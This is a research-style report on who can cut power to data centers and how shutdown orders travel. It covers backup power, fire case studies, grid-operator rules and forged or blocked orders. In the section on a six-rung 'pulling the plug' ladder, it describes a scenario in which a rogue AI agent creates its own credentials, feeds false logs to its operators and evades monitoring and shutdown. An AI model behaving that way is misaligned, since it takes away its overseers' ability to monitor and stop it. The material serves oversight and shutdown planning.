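# Who can cut power to a data center, and how well the chain of command resists forged orders

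## What has to be switched off before a data center goes dark

A data center is a building or campus that houses thousands of computers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. The largest ones now being built for artificial intelligence need as much power as a midsize or large American city, as Behr reported in *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* (2026). De-energizing a data center means cutting off every source of power to its equipment, including the public grid and the on-site batteries and generators. Firefighters and electricians have long had reasons to want this done. AI has added another, because cutting power to the hardware would be the crudest way to stop a system that had escaped its operators' control.

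An order to cut power has to go to the right company. The utility owns the wires and switchgear that serve the site. The grid operator balances the regional power system and can instruct utilities to disconnect customers. The site operator runs the building and its electrical plant, and may not be the company whose AI runs there. At Microsoft's Fairwater site outside Atlanta, for instance, the developer QTS built the facility, Microsoft rents it and owns the chips, and OpenAI probably trains models on them, according to *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of AI data centers. Because of how sites are wired, ordinarily only the site operator can reach every source of power.

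### From the utility feed to the rack

Grid power arrives over the utility feed, usually at high voltage, and transformers lower the voltage in stages. Switchgear, meaning banks of heavy breakers and switches, then divides the power among the building's halls and can isolate any one branch. Each branch passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries or flywheels that can keep the computers running for seconds or minutes after their supply is cut. From there, smaller panels distribute the power to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Many sites run two of these paths and give each server two power cords, one from each path, so opening a breaker on one path leaves the server running on the other.

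Generators connect at the switchgear. They and the owner's other backup equipment are on the site's side of the utility connection, downstream of the utility's own breaker. If the utility opens that breaker, the equipment responds as it would to an outage caused by a storm.

Shalin Savalia, who designs these systems at Amazon Web Services, described the response in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. An electronic switch operates within a fraction of one cycle of the alternating current (a full cycle lasts about 17 milliseconds in North America), and the UPS starts feeding the computers from its batteries. The generators receive a start signal, and the site "keeps computing without dropping a transaction." Staff don't have to do anything, and often there is no bang or smoke.

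The type of UPS matters to anyone trying to cut all power to a data center. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's power grids, describes the main types in its January 2025 *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. A centralized UPS typically handles 2 to 5 megawatts (MW) from its own battery bank. A decentralized design uses small units in the racks, each handling about 3 to 4 kilowatts. A rotary UPS stores energy in a spinning flywheel and engages a diesel engine before the flywheel runs down.

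A site drawing 100 MW would need roughly 20 to 50 of the centralized units, or 25,000 to 33,000 of the rack-mounted ones, before counting spares. Rack-mounted batteries hold the last few minutes of stored energy in the same cabinets as the servers, downstream of every breaker in the electrical rooms. Some buildings also have an emergency power-off, a control that disconnects the computer equipment in a room or zone at once.

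### How long the backup lasts

In a full outage, batteries can power a data center for minutes, which according to NERC is long enough for a generator to start and take over. Generators can then run for hours or days, depending on fuel. Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) notes that most data center operators use diesel generators for this purpose.

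Suppose a hypothetical data center draws a steady 100 MW. To carry it for five minutes, or one-twelfth of an hour, the batteries must hold 100 ÷ 12, or about 8.3 megawatt-hours. The generators must then supply 100,000 kilowatt-hours every hour. If they burn 0.07 gallons of diesel per kilowatt-hour, they use 7,000 gallons an hour, or 336,000 gallons over 48 hours.

The five minutes, the burn rate and the 48 hours are all assumed round numbers, but there is a published minimum for the fuel store. The Uptime Institute, which grades data centers in tiers by resilience, requires at least 12 hours of fuel for the generator plant at "N" capacity, according to the trade magazine Mission Critical. N means just enough equipment to carry the load, with no spare capacity. At the invented site, 12 hours of fuel is 84,000 gallons.

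At the better-protected sites, the generators can run for as long as they have fuel. Caterpillar's *Application of Cat® Generator Sets* (2013) quotes the Uptime Institute's rule for Tier III and Tier IV sites, under which generators "shall not have a limitation on consecutive hours of operation" at that load. Such a site can lose the grid and run for half a day on the minimum tank, then for as long as tankers keep delivering fuel. Only owners who want the certificate have to meet the minimum, so a planner needs to know the actual tank size at each site.

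### Northern Virginia, July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, which diverts surges to the ground, failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. NERC's review gives the line's location only as the Eastern Interconnection, the grid covering the eastern half of the continent. PJM, the grid operator, places the failure in the utility Dominion's zone, and Behr places it in Virginia.

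The failure left a permanent short circuit. The line's automatic controls tried to restore service three times from each end, but the short circuit was still there, and the system had six faults in 82 seconds. Protective equipment cleared each fault within 66 milliseconds, as it should, but nearby voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal each time.

About 1,500 MW of demand then dropped off the grid, all of it from data centers. The sites' own protection systems had switched them to backup power, and NERC found that utility equipment had not disconnected any of the load.

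Most of the loss came from controls that count voltage disturbances, which data center owners described to NERC. A typical scheme moves the site to backup after three disturbances within a minute and keeps it there until a person reconnects it. The third sag came about 16 seconds after the first, and roughly 1,260 MW then dropped off the grid and did not return for hours. Rotary UPS systems also tend to need someone to transfer the load back by hand, whereas a battery UPS without a counter returns to the grid automatically once the voltage recovers.

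The grid remained stable. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, compared with the normal 60, and settled in about four minutes. Voltage reached 7 percent above normal, and operators took capacitor banks out of service to lower it.

The event is limited evidence about a deliberate cut because the grid stayed up and staff could reconnect whenever they chose, so it tested hours of backup rather than days. NERC's review also covers only the load and does not record what the servers were doing. Still, 1,500 MW of load switched to backup power without any instruction from the utility, and most of it returned to the grid only when people at the sites reconnected it. A utility that cut the feed on purpose would trigger the same switch to backup.

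PJM lists another transfer of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and the largest in its history on July 22, 2026. That morning, a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia failed and 2,970 MW of data center load started moving to backup. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second wave of 1,099 MW to transfer. PJM puts the whole transfer at about 3,800 MW, somewhat less than the sum of the two waves, and says it had generation and demand back within limits in nine minutes. Disconnecting several large sites at once may likewise cause nearby data centers to move to backup.

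### Sites with no backup, and sites with no grid

Some AI sites have less backup power. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the Atlanta site's grid supply as reliable enough to do without on-site generation, UPS systems and dual power cords for its GPUs, the chips that do the AI work. Leaving them out saves money and gets the site running sooner. Epoch AI estimates that the computers there can draw 636 MW. If Microsoft built the site as described, disconnecting the utility feed would stop the GPUs almost at once, though storage and network equipment may well have its own backup power.

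Other owners instead generate their own electricity as the main supply. The industry calls this behind-the-meter generation because the plant is on the customer's side of the utility's meter. A site with standby diesels can run for only a limited time after losing the grid, but a site that runs on its own gas turbines is unaffected. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a report from the market research firm Cleanview, describes a plant for Meta's data center in El Paso that will have 813 gas generators of 450 kilowatts each and will run off-grid for its first five years. During those years, no electric utility will have a feed to disconnect, and a complete shutdown will require stopping all 813 generators or cutting off their gas.

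Many sites fall somewhere in between. At Stargate Abilene in Texas, ten turbines supply 360 MW so that AI training can begin before the full grid connection is ready. State law has helped such projects. A 2025 West Virginia statute lets data centers of 90 MW or more generate and consume their own power independently of state-regulated utilities, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Power System Implications of Operating Large Loads* (2025). Thomas suggests that a 2025 Texas law may also have sped up the move to private power by letting the grid operator disconnect loads above 75 MW when the grid is under stress.

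Plans for this arrangement had become very common by late 2026. Around the middle of the year, Thomas counted 59 such sites with about 90 gigawatts (GW) of planned generation, more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the United States. Only about 2 GW was running, at four projects, and three-quarters of that was at xAI's two Colossus sites near Memphis. Thomas's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (2026) reports that by October 21, announcements had passed 100 GW and operating capacity had nearly doubled. A month later, Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, gave Cleanview's figures as 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction.

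Those numbers are not fully consistent. Thomas counted only 1.1 GW of generation under construction at mid-year and wrote in October that the figure had roughly quadrupled, which would be about 4.4 GW, well below 15.8 GW. Cleanview rebuilt its tracker in between, so part of the jump probably comes from a change in how it counts.

BloombergNEF, another research firm, also counts far more on-site gas capacity planned than operating. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) puts the firm's March count at 2 GW operating worldwide and about 114 GW planned. By November, proposals had reached 181 GW, including 165 GW in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers*, which adds that BloombergNEF does not present the total as a forecast. S&P Global writes that most analysts expect on-site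 plants to supply data centers until the grid can meet their demand, and cites a projection that such plants will meet about a quarter of new data center demand by 2030.

The data centers that disconnected from the grid in Virginia one morning in July 2026 were drawing 3.8 GW, more than three-quarters of what all the on-site gas plants in Cleanview's November count could produce. In late 2026, the typical data center still ran on the public grid, with diesel generators as backup.

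### The last rung of the ladder

Cutting the grid connection is also the last thing anyone should expect to try against a runaway AI. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), arranges the possible responses as a ladder with six rungs. It addresses loss of control, in which human oversight no longer constrains an autonomous AI system. In the table, the developer is the company that made the model, the deployer is the company that puts it into use, and a colocation operator rents out data center space to other firms.

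| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, or revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on hardware outside the developer's control |
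| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | There are many private parties to reach, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

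Cutting power comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive response. It becomes relevant if the developer will not act, if it cannot act, if its own credentials and monitoring have been turned against it, or if nobody can agree in time that the system is out of control. Colgan and colleagues argue that these four failures would tend to occur together, because a capable system could cause them by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. A planner therefore should not multiply four small probabilities and conclude that the risk is negligible. They add that the least drastic measures already show signs of trouble, since AI agents in testing may be able to get around monitoring, and some have acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators.

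In their deliberately modest scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation data center. Over several weeks, the resulting agent gains access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and creates new credentials for itself under the firm's billing account. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer has no operational control over the adapted copy or the machines it runs on.

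This requires an AI that can defeat the first five rungs but can't transfer itself to computers elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device, and that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if a system can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. This caveat deserves more than a footnote, because running a trained model takes far less computing than training it did, so the places it could run are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the giant campuses. The system can also keep trying to transfer until the servers lose power, and twelve hours of diesel gives it a long time to do so if it still has a network connection.

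The wiring also makes rung 6 depend on rung 4 more than the ladder suggests. At a site with working backup, disconnecting the grid doesn't stop the data center until someone on the premises shuts down the generators and isolates the batteries, which is the site operator's job. If the operator refuses, someone else has to get it done there (firefighters sometimes have generators cut in a fire). Colgan and colleagues call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop". They see the courts as the realistic route when private firms will not act, and they doubt that any US official could lawfully cut the power fast enough.

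### Deciding, passing on, carrying out

An order to cut power passes through an authority chain, the sequence of people who decide on a shutdown, pass on the order and carry it out. In a fire, one shift supervisor may do all three within a minute. In an AI emergency, an executive, an official or a judge might make the decision, and the order might then go through one or more control rooms to a technician who has never met anyone further up the chain. At an ordinary site with backup generators, the chain also has to split, because the person who can open the utility's breaker and the person who can stop the generators work for different companies.

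The chain of command can fail in two ways. In a false shutdown, someone cuts the power because they believe a forged or mistaken order. In a blocked shutdown, a genuine order fails because people disbelieve, delay or countermand it, or because it never reaches them.

Thomas puts the revenue of an AI data center at $10 million to $12 million per megawatt per year, so a false shutdown of a 100 MW site would lose about $3 million in revenue per day, not counting damage or the cost of restarting. The harm from a blocked shutdown has no comparable estimate because it depends on what the order was supposed to stop. Precautions against one failure tend to make the other more likely. Every extra check makes the recipient less likely to act on a forgery, but it also adds a point where a genuine order can stall.

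A data center with less backup power is easier to shut down, whether the order is legitimate or forged. If a forged instruction fooled only the utility, an ordinary site would switch to its generators and the computers would keep running, much as Savalia describes. The same forgery could stop hundreds of megawatts of GPUs at a site built like Microsoft's in Atlanta.

An order to shut down a data center can also fail even if everyone in the chain of command believes it, passes it on promptly and obeys it. If it names only the grid connection, the servers will still be running on diesel generators an hour later. The order has to cover every source of power at that site, and the people who know what those are mostly work there.

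## People at the site: operators, electricians and firefighters

A few people in an electrical room carry out the order to shut down a data center, whoever gives it, and at night there may be very few of them. When fire broke out at the French cloud company OVHcloud's Strasbourg site in March 2021, a guard and two technicians were on duty for four working buildings, according to *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022) by BEA-RI, France's bureau for investigating industrial accidents.

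Job titles vary from site to site, but the division of labor is fairly standard. The facility manager is responsible for the building's electrical plant and approves any work that could interrupt it. Shift engineers monitor the plant around the clock, start and stop generators, and move load from one electrical path to another. Qualified electricians do any work on the conductors themselves. US workplace rules define "qualified" by training and demonstrated skill rather than rank, so a manager can have the authority to order a shutdown but lack the qualification to carry it out by hand.

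If a life is in danger, operators generally want whoever is on shift to act first and explain afterwards. An order to shut down a working data center because of what its software is doing is more unusual. The engineer on shift can see nothing wrong, and nearly all the standing instructions are about keeping the power on, so the engineer will probably call the facility manager, who will probably call someone more senior.

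Many of the people who handle data center equipment are contractors rather than employees. South Korea's National Information Resources Service (NIRS), which runs the government's data centers, has about 300 civil servants and roughly 1,000 contract workers. A former NIRS official gave those figures to the National AI Strategy Committee, which published them in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), its reform plan after a fire crippled the NIRS center in Daejeon in September 2025.

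That fire started during a job that NIRS had given to two companies. *BAI* (2026), Financial News' account of the state audit, reports that one company handed its whole share to the other. The second company subcontracted its own share to a third, which brought in two firms that weren't registered for electrical work. NIRS heard in August that outside workers were coming and didn't check who employed them. Anyone auditing an authority chain should ask who will be at the breaker, because those workers may be employed by a firm that isn't named in the contract.

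### Landlords, tenants and developers

On a company-owned campus, the people who run the AI and the people who run the switchgear work for the same company. A senior executive can give both groups an order, and someone has the authority to settle any disagreement between them about it.

In a colocation building, control is split between the landlord and the tenants. The landlord sells space, cooling and power to several tenants, and its staff run the switchgear, the UPS and the generators. Each tenant controls the servers in its own hall or locked cage. An AI developer may rent servers from a cloud company that rents the hall. The developer can stop its own model, as long as the model still responds to its commands, but has no staff in the electrical room.

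The landlord knows which breaker feeds which hall but usually has little idea what the servers there are doing. The tenant knows that but can't reach the breaker. To carry out an order to cut off one particular AI system, somebody has to combine what the two know before the emergency. Otherwise the landlord's safest response to a vague order is to cut off every tenant or none.

Data center leases commonly promise near-continuous power and give the tenant credits, or a right to leave, if the landlord fails to supply it. A landlord that cuts off a tenant at another company's request risks a claim from that tenant and from any other tenant on the same circuit.

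In an emergency, a tenant may have no say in whether the power is cut. The internet company Kakao kept servers in a South Korean data center owned by SK Group, where batteries caught fire in the basement in October 2022. The fire department cut power to the building, according to *Failure Event*, an entry in the research institute EPRI's record of battery accidents. Kakao's messaging, finance and transport services went down, and the company said the unexpected shutoff had prevented it from recovering its data.

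Responsibility can also be unclear at government-run data centers. In Daejeon, NIRS rents its building from the telecoms company KT and runs the infrastructure, while each ministry runs its own software on it. Officials from one government body with systems there told the National AI Strategy Committee that this arrangement left responsibilities unclear and that they had no single channel for dealing with NIRS. The committee found that nobody was in overall charge of managing a crisis.

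### The emergency power-off

The fastest way to stop the computers in one room is the emergency power-off, often a red button under a cover. In the United States, it is usually there because of Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes as NFPA 70.

Article 645 is optional. Designers of computer rooms can use its more relaxed wiring rules, for example for cables under a raised floor, if the room meets a list of conditions, including having a means of disconnecting the equipment. If the owner follows the code's ordinary wiring rules instead, Article 645 doesn't require the button.

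If an owner uses the article, the control must cut power to all the electronic equipment in the room or in a designated zone of it. A similar control must stop the dedicated air conditioning and close the fire and smoke dampers, though a single control may do both jobs. The controls must be easy for authorized staff and firefighters to reach in a fire. Any UPS in the room must also shut off, with its battery disconnected from its load. The article exempts sources up to 750 volt-amperes, but rack-mounted battery units exceed that limit.

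The code also makes an exception for critical operations data systems, which must run continuously for public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. The business continuity category could include almost any commercial data center. The operator may leave out the remote control if it maintains an approved procedure for removing power, has smoke detection and suitable fire suppression, meets certain cabling rules, and keeps qualified staff continuously available to meet and advise firefighters.

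NFPA 75, the association's standard on fire protection for computer equipment, has matching provisions on disconnecting the equipment and its ventilation, and calls for emergency planning. Both documents bind an owner only where a state or city has adopted them, in whichever edition it chose, and the local inspector decides what counts as approved. A planner therefore can't assume that a given room has or lacks an emergency power-off.

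Many operators would rather not have an emergency power-off button. One press stops every server in the zone without anyone else's approval, and it can't be undone. Servers that lose power while writing data can corrupt it, and a full room takes far longer to restart than to stop. Where operators must install the button, they add covers, alarms or a second required action, all of which the code allows, and they divide the room into zones so that a mistake shuts down fewer servers.

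In January 2005, the blogging service LiveJournal lost both main and backup power to its servers in a Seattle colocation building. LiveJournal told its users that another customer of the building had pressed the emergency power-off button. The company took about a day to restore the service and spent much of that time checking and repairing databases.

A person can do the same damage without the button. In May 2017 a power failure at a British Airways data center near Heathrow disrupted travel for about 75,000 passengers. Willie Walsh, then chief executive of the airline's parent company, said an engineer had disconnected a power supply and the worst damage came from a surge when the power returned. Walsh said the engineer had permission to be in the building but not to do that work.

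Two accidents aren't enough to establish how often this happens, and companies have little reason to publicize their own. But in each case the person had a legitimate reason to be inside, so better screening at the front door would not have helped. The British Airways case also shows the danger of restoring power in a hurry, which staff will want to do once they realize that a shutdown order was false.

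An emergency power-off cuts power to only one room or zone, and a large campus has many of these. The generators outside may keep running with no load, and the next hall may be unaffected.

### Isolation, locks and a dead circuit

A planned shutdown is slower and more thorough. It follows a written procedure that lists each switching step in order, who is responsible, and how to back out. IT staff first move or stop the workloads and shut the servers down cleanly. Engineers then take the generators out of automatic start before opening the breakers and isolating the batteries.

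Before anyone works on the equipment, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's rule on electrical work (29 CFR 1910.333) requires the employer to disconnect the circuit from every source of energy and release any stored charge that could hurt someone. Push buttons, selector switches and interlocks can't be the only means of disconnecting it, so pressing the emergency power-off button doesn't by itself make a room legally safe to work in.

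The next step is lockout, in which workers put a lock and a tag on each switch they have opened so that nobody can close it while they work. A qualified person then tries the controls to confirm that the equipment won't restart, and tests the conductors for voltage, including any voltage fed back from another source. Above 600 volts, the tester has to check the meter immediately before and after the test. Because the reading is taken directly at the conductor, it doesn't depend on the site's monitoring software being right.

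Normally only the worker who applied a lock may remove it. If that worker has left the workplace, the rule lets someone else remove it, but only after the employer has confirmed the absence. The employer must also tell the worker that the lock was removed before their next shift begins. An electrician with a padlock therefore has nearly a veto over turning the power back on, even against a chief executive.

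The Daejeon fire began during a job that needed all these precautions. Workers were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a server room because NIRS had recognized the fire risk after the 2022 blaze that took down Kakao. Two days after the fire, an NIRS official said that the workers had shut off the power before disconnecting the cables and that sparks appeared anyway (The Korea Times, 2025). A year later, the auditors concluded that the workers had dismantled the racks without fully cutting their power and had not properly insulated the cable terminals. The auditors presume that the fire started with sparks between two neighboring battery racks, according to Financial News.

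The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a charged battery stays live after someone cuts its supply. A person can truthfully say "we turned the power off" while the rack is still dangerous. The same ambiguity could make an emergency shutdown fail, so the order should require a measurement and specify where to take it.

Few organizations practice any of this at full scale, because a realistic drill stops the service. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state-owned electricity company, is an exception. It cuts power to its entire headquarters without warning and makes staff restore service at a second site. A company official told the National AI Strategy Committee that such drills depend on whether the organization's head is willing to hold them.

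### What a fire officer may order

Firefighters have the clearest legal power to override a site operator. Most US states and many cities base their rules on model codes published by the International Code Council, a private body. Under its International Fire Code, the officer in charge at a fire may direct whatever operations are necessary to control it. The fire code official may authorize disconnecting utility service to carry out emergency operations safely or to eliminate an immediate hazard.

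The council's International Building Code similarly lets building officials authorize disconnection when there is an immediate hazard to life or property. The official must notify the utility beforehand, and also the owner and occupants where possible. If the owner and occupants weren't notified beforehand, the official must write to them as soon as practical afterwards.

These disconnection clauses cover only utility service. To stop the generators, a fire officer has to rely on the broader authority to direct operations. Firefighters in Houston used that authority in 2008, when they told the hosting company The Planet not to start its backup generators after an electrical explosion at its data center. About 9,000 servers stayed off even though the explosion had not damaged them.

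South Korean law is more explicit. Article 27 of its Framework Act on Fire Services lets the head of a fire headquarters, fire station or fire brigade take necessary measures at gas, electrical and oil facilities, including shutting off the supply, to prevent a fire or stop it from spreading.

In both countries, firefighters' legal authority to cut electricity depends on fire or physical danger. A fire captain would have no obvious legal ground for shutting down a misbehaving AI system in a building with no fire or smoke.

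Firefighters with the legal authority to cut power may also not know which switch to open. They don't normally operate high-voltage equipment, so they ask the site's staff or the utility to do it. They also need plans of the building. Korea's acting fire chief, Kim Seungryong, told parliament that his crews had trouble getting the blueprints during the Daejeon fire, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Comprehensive Inspection of Battery Room Separation in Public and Private Data Centers* (2025).

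*Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that five months before the Daejeon fire, the National Fire Agency decided to inspect the site, but an NIRS official refused because the server rooms were a security zone. Keeping strangers out of server rooms is sensible protection against sabotage. However, an inspection might have helped the firefighters know the building better before they had to make those rooms safe.

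### Three fires, three ways of cutting the power

The fires in Strasbourg and Daejeon led to official investigations. The public record of the third fire, at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, consists mainly of the company's own status updates, which 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes at length.

| Fire | Who cut the power | How long it took | Who allowed it back on |
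|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, UAE, March 2026 | The fire department, including the generators | Not published | An authority that AWS did not name; AWS was still waiting about five hours after the strike |
| OVHcloud, Strasbourg, March 2021 | OVHcloud staff for the backup power, the utility for the grid feed | 52 minutes from the order to the grid cut, about 92 minutes until the site was safe | Not published; safety checks came first |
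| NIRS, Daejeon, September 2025 | Not published | About 2 hours 47 minutes for the burning room, 10 hours for the whole center | Not published; a staged restart began the next day |

The UAE case looks like the most straightforward of the three. Drones struck the AWS building at about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, during Iran's retaliation for US and Israeli attacks, and started a fire. The fire department shut off both the facility's power and its generators, and AWS didn't mention any dispute over the shutdown. Nobody had reason to doubt that the order was genuine, because the building was on fire and the firefighters were there in person.

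It is unclear how quickly the firefighters cut the power. The times given in Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* put AWS's first report of a localized power problem 49 minutes after the strike, but the strike itself could have caused that problem.

Getting the power back took much longer, and AWS, which owned the servers, could not decide when to restart them. At 9:41 p.m. it was "still awaiting permission to turn the power back on", and the next day Kanchwala (2026), in *Amazon Data Center In UAE Hit By Unknown Objects*, reported that the power was still off, with no estimate for its return. AWS later said that recovery would require repairing the building, cooling and power systems and coordinating with local authorities. The water that put out the fire had caused some of the damage.

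Staff at the Daejeon data center were reluctant to cut the power. The fire began at about 8:15 p.m. on September 26, and power to the burning room went off at 11:02 p.m., according to the National AI Strategy Committee's timeline. The center's fire manual called for cutting power to the computer room as an initial measure. Auditors found that staff had not done so by the time firefighters arrived, and that staff then asked the crews not to use water, out of concern for the equipment. The manual was kept on PCs, according to the headline of 김 (2026), *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*.

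The rest of the center ran for hours more. All 709 of its information systems went down between 2:50 and 6:20 the next morning, a long enough period to suggest that staff were shutting them down in stages. The fire was out by 6 p.m. that day. Cooling in the less damaged rooms came back at 5:30 the following morning, and the network and security equipment at 11:25. Staff began restoring the government's systems at 8 that evening.

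NIRS's 2025 manual had no recovery targets, and nobody had decided in advance which systems to restore first, so staff started with the rooms that had suffered the most damage. Twelve of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore, according to Financial News, and full recovery took 95 days. The center estimated its losses at 59.7 billion won (about $44 million), while the auditors, who included social costs, estimated 351.1 billion won.

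The staff at Daejeon had spent their careers keeping servers on, and they kept trying to protect them during the fire. No one forged or countermanded an order. If staff hesitated to cut the power to a room that was visibly on fire, they would probably hesitate longer over an order whose reason they couldn't see.

Cutting the power at Strasbourg took an hour and a half, even though everyone agreed it had to be done. The alarm sounded at 12:35 a.m., and the guard called the fire service seven minutes later. According to BEA-RI, the order to cut the site's supply came at 12:58. Firefighters arrived a minute later and saw electrical arcs in the power room. They couldn't use large amounts of water until the electrical danger had passed.

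OVHcloud's staff first had to disable the generators' automatic start. They cut the backup power to the burning building at 1:13 and to the other three at 1:28. The site had no general cut-off that was easy to reach in a fire, so the local utility, Strasbourg Électricité Réseaux, had to cut the grid supply.

Before the utility's crew arrived, someone asked the utility whether it could switch off the substation feeding the burning building. The utility refused because the substation belonged to the customer. The crew reached the site at 1:27, but by then the fire was too close to the customer's equipment, and they didn't get permission to switch it off there. At 1:50 the utility instead cut the supply remotely from its own substation upstream. It could have done this without sending anyone, but nobody made the decision until the crew had seen the fire.

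Even then, the batteries kept the building live, and nobody on the scene knew precisely how long they would last. The utility estimated about 20 minutes. Firefighters still found current in the building at 2:14, 24 minutes after the cut. BEA-RI judges that the site was electrically safe from about 2:30, but its chronology of the firefighting gives 3:28 as the time when the current was completely gone. The whole building was ablaze by 2:00 and was a total loss. The fire took about 3.6 million websites offline at its peak.

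BEA-RI lists the slow electrical shutdown as one of several contributing factors in the fire. The building also drew in outside air for cooling, which let smoke and flames spread, had no automatic extinguishing system, and had only one fire hydrant, which delivered too little water. BEA-RI credits OVHcloud's on-call staff with making the shutdown possible, since the fire service had no prepared plan for the site.

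BEA-RI recommends that data centers be able to isolate themselves from the grid without waiting for an outside company, following emergency procedures that staff rehearse, preferably with the fire service. At Strasbourg, this could have saved up to 52 minutes. It would also let one person cut power to a whole site, as a careless customer in Seattle cut power to LiveJournal's servers, so a forged order would have to fool only that person.

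## Utilities and grid operators: how an order to disconnect is passed down

Utilities disconnect individual customers every working day, mostly over unpaid bills. When a region runs short of electricity, they can also cut off thousands of customers within minutes. They have practiced this for decades and have clear rules about who may give the order. Those rules are all meant to protect the grid, so they are poorly suited to cutting power in order to stop a computer.

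### From the regional control room to the breaker

In the United States, the reliability coordinator is at the top of the chain of command and monitors a whole region. Below it, transmission operators run the high-voltage lines in their own areas. The local utility's control room operates the breakers that serve customers, mostly by remote control. It sends a field crew if a breaker doesn't respond or if someone needs to check in person that it is open.

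Another body, the balancing authority, keeps generation equal to demand and can also give instructions. One organization often holds several of these roles. PJM is the reliability coordinator, the balancing authority and a transmission operator for its region, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) holds the same three roles for most of Texas. People usually call either one a "grid operator".

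NERC's reliability standards make the instructions binding, with fines that can exceed $1 million per violation per day. IRO-001 requires a reliability coordinator to protect its area by acting directly or by issuing Operating Instructions, which are commands to change or preserve the state of equipment on the bulk grid. Transmission operators, balancing authorities, power plant operators and distribution utilities must comply. TOP-001 gives transmission operators and balancing authorities similar power over the companies below them. EOP-011 requires both to have emergency plans, including plans for operators to shed load manually and quickly enough to help.

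A recipient may refuse an instruction only if following it is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements, and must then tell whoever issued it. NERC wrote these duties for companies that run the grid, so they don't bind a data center that only consumes power. The grid operator normally sends its command through the data center's utility, which can open the breaker whether or not the customer agrees.

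None of these standards concern what a customer does with the electricity. If a reliability coordinator told a utility to disconnect a data center because of the software running there, while the grid was healthy, the utility would have a plausible reason to refuse. Cutting off a customer without legal grounds would probably breach its duty to provide service. But the control room might never learn why the order was given, because an Operating Instruction doesn't have to include an explanation and its recipients are trained to act within minutes.

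A grid operator could, however, order a disconnection if the site itself endangered the grid. Training a large AI model can make a data center's demand swing sharply within seconds, which might threaten other equipment. It would be a bad idea for an official to present an AI emergency as a grid emergency in order to use the grid's working chain of command. Control room staff might take other actions to correct a fault that didn't exist, and they would have reason to doubt the next urgent call.

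### Who loses power in a shortage

EOP-011 defines three alert levels for power shortages. At level 1, all available generation is in use. At level 2, the grid operator is using measures to reduce demand, such as calling on customers who have agreed to cut back. At level 3, it is cutting off, or about to cut off, customers who expected an uninterrupted supply.

The grid operator generally tells utilities how many megawatts to shed, without naming customers. Each utility has a share, often based on its part of peak demand, and its control room chooses which circuits to open. The control room usually rotates the outages so that no neighborhood is without power for too long. Utilities try to spare circuits that serve hospitals and other essential sites. They also reserve some circuits for automatic relays, which disconnect customers without a human order if the grid's frequency falls too far.

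In February 2021, during Winter Storm Uri, ERCOT ordered utilities to shed as much as 20,000 MW of load. Some utilities had too few unprotected circuits to rotate the outages, so the same households went without power for days. According to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*, millions of households lost power and at least 246 people died, while some industrial sites kept power. Very large customers often connect directly to transmission lines, so disconnecting neighborhood circuits doesn't affect them.

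### Senate Bill 6

The Texas legislature responded to that imbalance, and to a rush of new data centers, with Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) lists four aims, including protecting households from outages by making large users share the burden of load shedding, but stopping dangerous software is not one of them.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* contains several separate arrangements for cutting power, which apply to different customers and give different amounts of warning. The law quickly became known as a "kill switch" for data centers, a name that misleadingly suggests one button at ERCOT.

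| Arrangement | Which sites | How the order travels | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start backup generators or cut demand | New or expanded sites above 75 MW whose backup can carry at least half their demand | ERCOT directs the utility, which requires the customer to act | "Reasonable notice" that such an order may come |
| Disconnection during load shedding | Customers at transmission voltage that connect after 2025, except critical industrial and gas sites | ERCOT orders load shedding and the utility curtails the site | No fixed period; the utility confers with the customer "to the extent feasible" |
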